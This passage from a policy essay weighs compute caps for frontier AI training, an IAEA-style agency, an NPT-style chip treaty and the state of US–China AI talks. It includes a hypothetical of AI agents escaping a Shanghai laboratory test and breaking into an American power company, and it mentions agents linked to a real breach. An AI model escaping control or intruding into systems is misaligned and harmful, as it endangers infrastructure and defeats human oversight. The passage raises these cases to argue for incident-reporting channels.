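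| 10²⁵ FLOP | 320 | $10 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 3,200 | $100 million |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 32,000 | $1 billion |

A university department anywhere could break the lowest cap, but breaking the highest would take an industrial data centre, and few countries have many of those. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it had identified, and China about 15%. The survey covered only a small part of the world's capacity, but it suggests that the US and Chinese governments could enforce a high cap for a time. Enforcing a low cap would require the cooperation of almost every country.

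### An agency modelled on the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons. Governments declare their nuclear material, and inspectors compare the declarations with what they find. If something is missing, the agency's board can refer the country to the UN Security Council.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar International AI Agency. Each country would first regulate its own companies, requiring them to give notice of large training runs and perhaps later to get approval for them. The agency would then monitor whether national regulators meet a common standard. It could grow out of the network of safety institutes, starting with shared model tests and moving on to trial inspections of data centres. Like the IAEA,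 it would share the technology's benefits, which would give countries without frontier companies a reason to join.

Belfield defends the comparison between AI and nuclear controls mainly by arguing that fewer companies make AI chips than nuclear equipment. Each item under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Koonin argues that the comparison fails because AI training leaves no distinctive trace like those IAEA inspectors can find.

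Both are right about different parts of the process. Governments can trace chips, so an agency could learn who is able to train a very large model. It would have more trouble finding out what those chips are doing, and it could not track the model's weights after training. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic than Koonin, arguing that governments can constrain frontier development in ways outsiders can verify and audit. Large clusters and independent audits make that plausible for a high compute cap. It is less plausible for a low cap, where Belfield's argument also weakens. He concedes that advances in distributed training would make his proposals much less compelling.

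An AI agency would have a harder job than the IAEA. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly what a country needs for one bomb, and that amount stays the same from year to year. An AI agency would have to search for ever smaller clusters, because the compute needed for a given AI ability falls each year. The IAEA also aims to detect the diversion of such material within a month, which could be too slow for AI because 10,000 hidden H100s could finish training a large model in that time.

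Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, point out that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Üzümcü used to lead the agency that enforces the chemical weapons ban. That ban may be a better model for inspections because chemical plants, like data centres, have many legitimate uses. But the treaty also shows how reluctant governments are to confront one another. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, but none did in the treaty's first 28 years.

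### A treaty modelled on the NPT

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, five nuclear powers keep their weapons but promise to work towards disarmament, and the other members give up nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Almost every country has joined. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built weapons, and North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

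Belfield's counterpart is a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries with a regulator certified by the AI agency could import the most advanced chips. Manufacturers would give each chip a unique number, and inspectors would audit a random sample to check that the chips were at their registered locations. Existing export controls mostly punish countries, but the agreement would use them to reward any country whose regulator was certified.

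The comparison with the NPT has a basic weakness for training limits, because the NPT let the leading powers keep their weapons, while a compute limit would restrict the leaders first. Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs in a joint project, which would resemble the NPT's division of states into two groups. China would be unlikely to accept a treaty that restricted its laboratories but not that project. A limit that applied equally to the United States and China would be closer to the arms treaties between Washington and Moscow. The last of these, New START, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

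Chip access also works better as an incentive for some countries than for others, and it is weakest for China, whose participation matters most. India or a Gulf state that wants large data centres has few alternatives to American chips, but China is building its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saw "a paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip that the United States lets China buy under licence. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. If so, better chips would still be valuable to China, but Beijing seems willing to do without them to be independent.

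American policy is also moving away from offering chips as a reward. AsiaOne reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. The Secure Chips Agreement would work only if the United States promised to sell China such chips in return for compliance, and China believed that the next president would keep the promise.

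Koonin doubts that any such incentive would be enough. He compares AI agreements with those on greenhouse gases, where countries signed commitments and then withdrew, revised their targets or let emissions rise. Leaving an AI agreement would be even more tempting, because AI brings military advantages as well as economic ones. He also expects open societies to comply visibly while authoritarian states comply only when it suits them.

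The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is a counterexample. It restricted trade with countries outside it and paid poorer members to switch to safer chemicals, and every UN member eventually joined. But companies soon found substitutes for the banned chemicals. No comparable substitute exists for a more capable AI model, so Koonin's comparison with greenhouse gases is probably closer.

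A limit has more public support than Koonin allows. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast. The pollsters did not ask whether respondents would accept a treaty with China or give up particular benefits.

The hardest part of the nuclear treaties to copy is the response to breaches. The IAEA's last resort is the Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any punishment against themselves. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact that relies on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes instead of trust. Between two equals, the most credible brake may be reciprocity, where if one country trains above the cap, the other is allowed to do the same. This deters cheating as long as the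 other side notices early enough to catch up, but a single proven violation could end the whole agreement.

### Where the US–China talks stand

The United States and China have so far discussed warnings and testing but have announced nothing on training compute. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September that they had held their first AI dialogue. Two days later, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced a channel for AI-related incidents, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

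Bessent described the American plans on 10 November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

Suppose AI agents from a laboratory in Shanghai escape during a test and break into an American power company. The company's staff see an attack from China, and officials in Washington may take it for an act of the Chinese state. If Beijing called within the hour and shared the network addresses the agents were using, it could help the company block them and prevent retaliation. But officials in Beijing might hesitate to call, because they would be revealing that a Chinese laboratory had lost control of a powerful model. Washington would also have to consider that a government could falsely describe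 a deliberate attack as a runaway test, so Beijing would need to provide evidence, such as the agents' logs.

It is unclear whether the channel would work in such a case. EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, reported on 17 November that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A government without a reporting law also depends on its companies to tell it about an incident voluntarily before it can warn anyone else. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the July breach until ten days after it began.

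When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump said the same day that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

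Bessent named one concrete result of the meeting, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. This goes further than the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's report of the meeting does not mention it, so it may amount to less than Bessent suggested. The reported agreement also concerns military use of AI, so it would not affect how companies train or release models.

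Trump's opposition to global regulation makes a compute treaty unlikely in the near future. Other leaders have asked for more. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed calls at the UN in September for pacing and coordination, but said that the urgency required practical solutions. The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi are to meet for the fourth time this year. Without agreeing on any regulation, they could make the channel more useful by naming the offices that answer it and deciding which events require a call. An agent's entry into a computer system in the other country would be a sensible first event to include.

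### Whether one market is enough to start

Supporters of deployment rules often argue that one large market can introduce them alone, whereas a limit on training needs nearly every country to take part. The claim about deployment rules is true for hosted models. The EU did not need American or Chinese consent to require safety frameworks and incident reports. A provider that has prepared these documents for Europe can adapt them for other governments at little extra cost.

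The claim is weaker when the victims are not the customers. The EU's rules control what companies sell in its market, so they do not protect a Dutch hospital from attackers who live elsewhere and use a model that its provider never offered in Europe. They also do not protect it against agents that escape from a laboratory abroad, or against the misuse of open weights once people have copied them. Against these dangers, deployment rules need the cooperation of the providers' home countries almost as much as a training limit does.

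The second half of the claim overstates how many countries a limit needs at the start. The United States could impose a high cap on its own companies and use its control over advanced chips to slow down foreign ones. These measures would restrain much of the world's frontier training from the first day. Josefely argues that a unilateral slowdown does not work because rivals keep going. That is probably right over several years, but over a few months it depends on how far ahead American companies are. A four-month halt to fix a serious safety problem would use up a third of a one-year lead, but it would put American companies behind if they led by only three months.

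A low cap would need nearly every country to join from the start, and inspectors able to look for small clusters in all of them. A government that wants to keep a limit possible could start with a high cap and the few countries able to exceed it, and use access to chips to bring in others. It would have to do this before better training methods let countries outside the agreement develop the same abilities.
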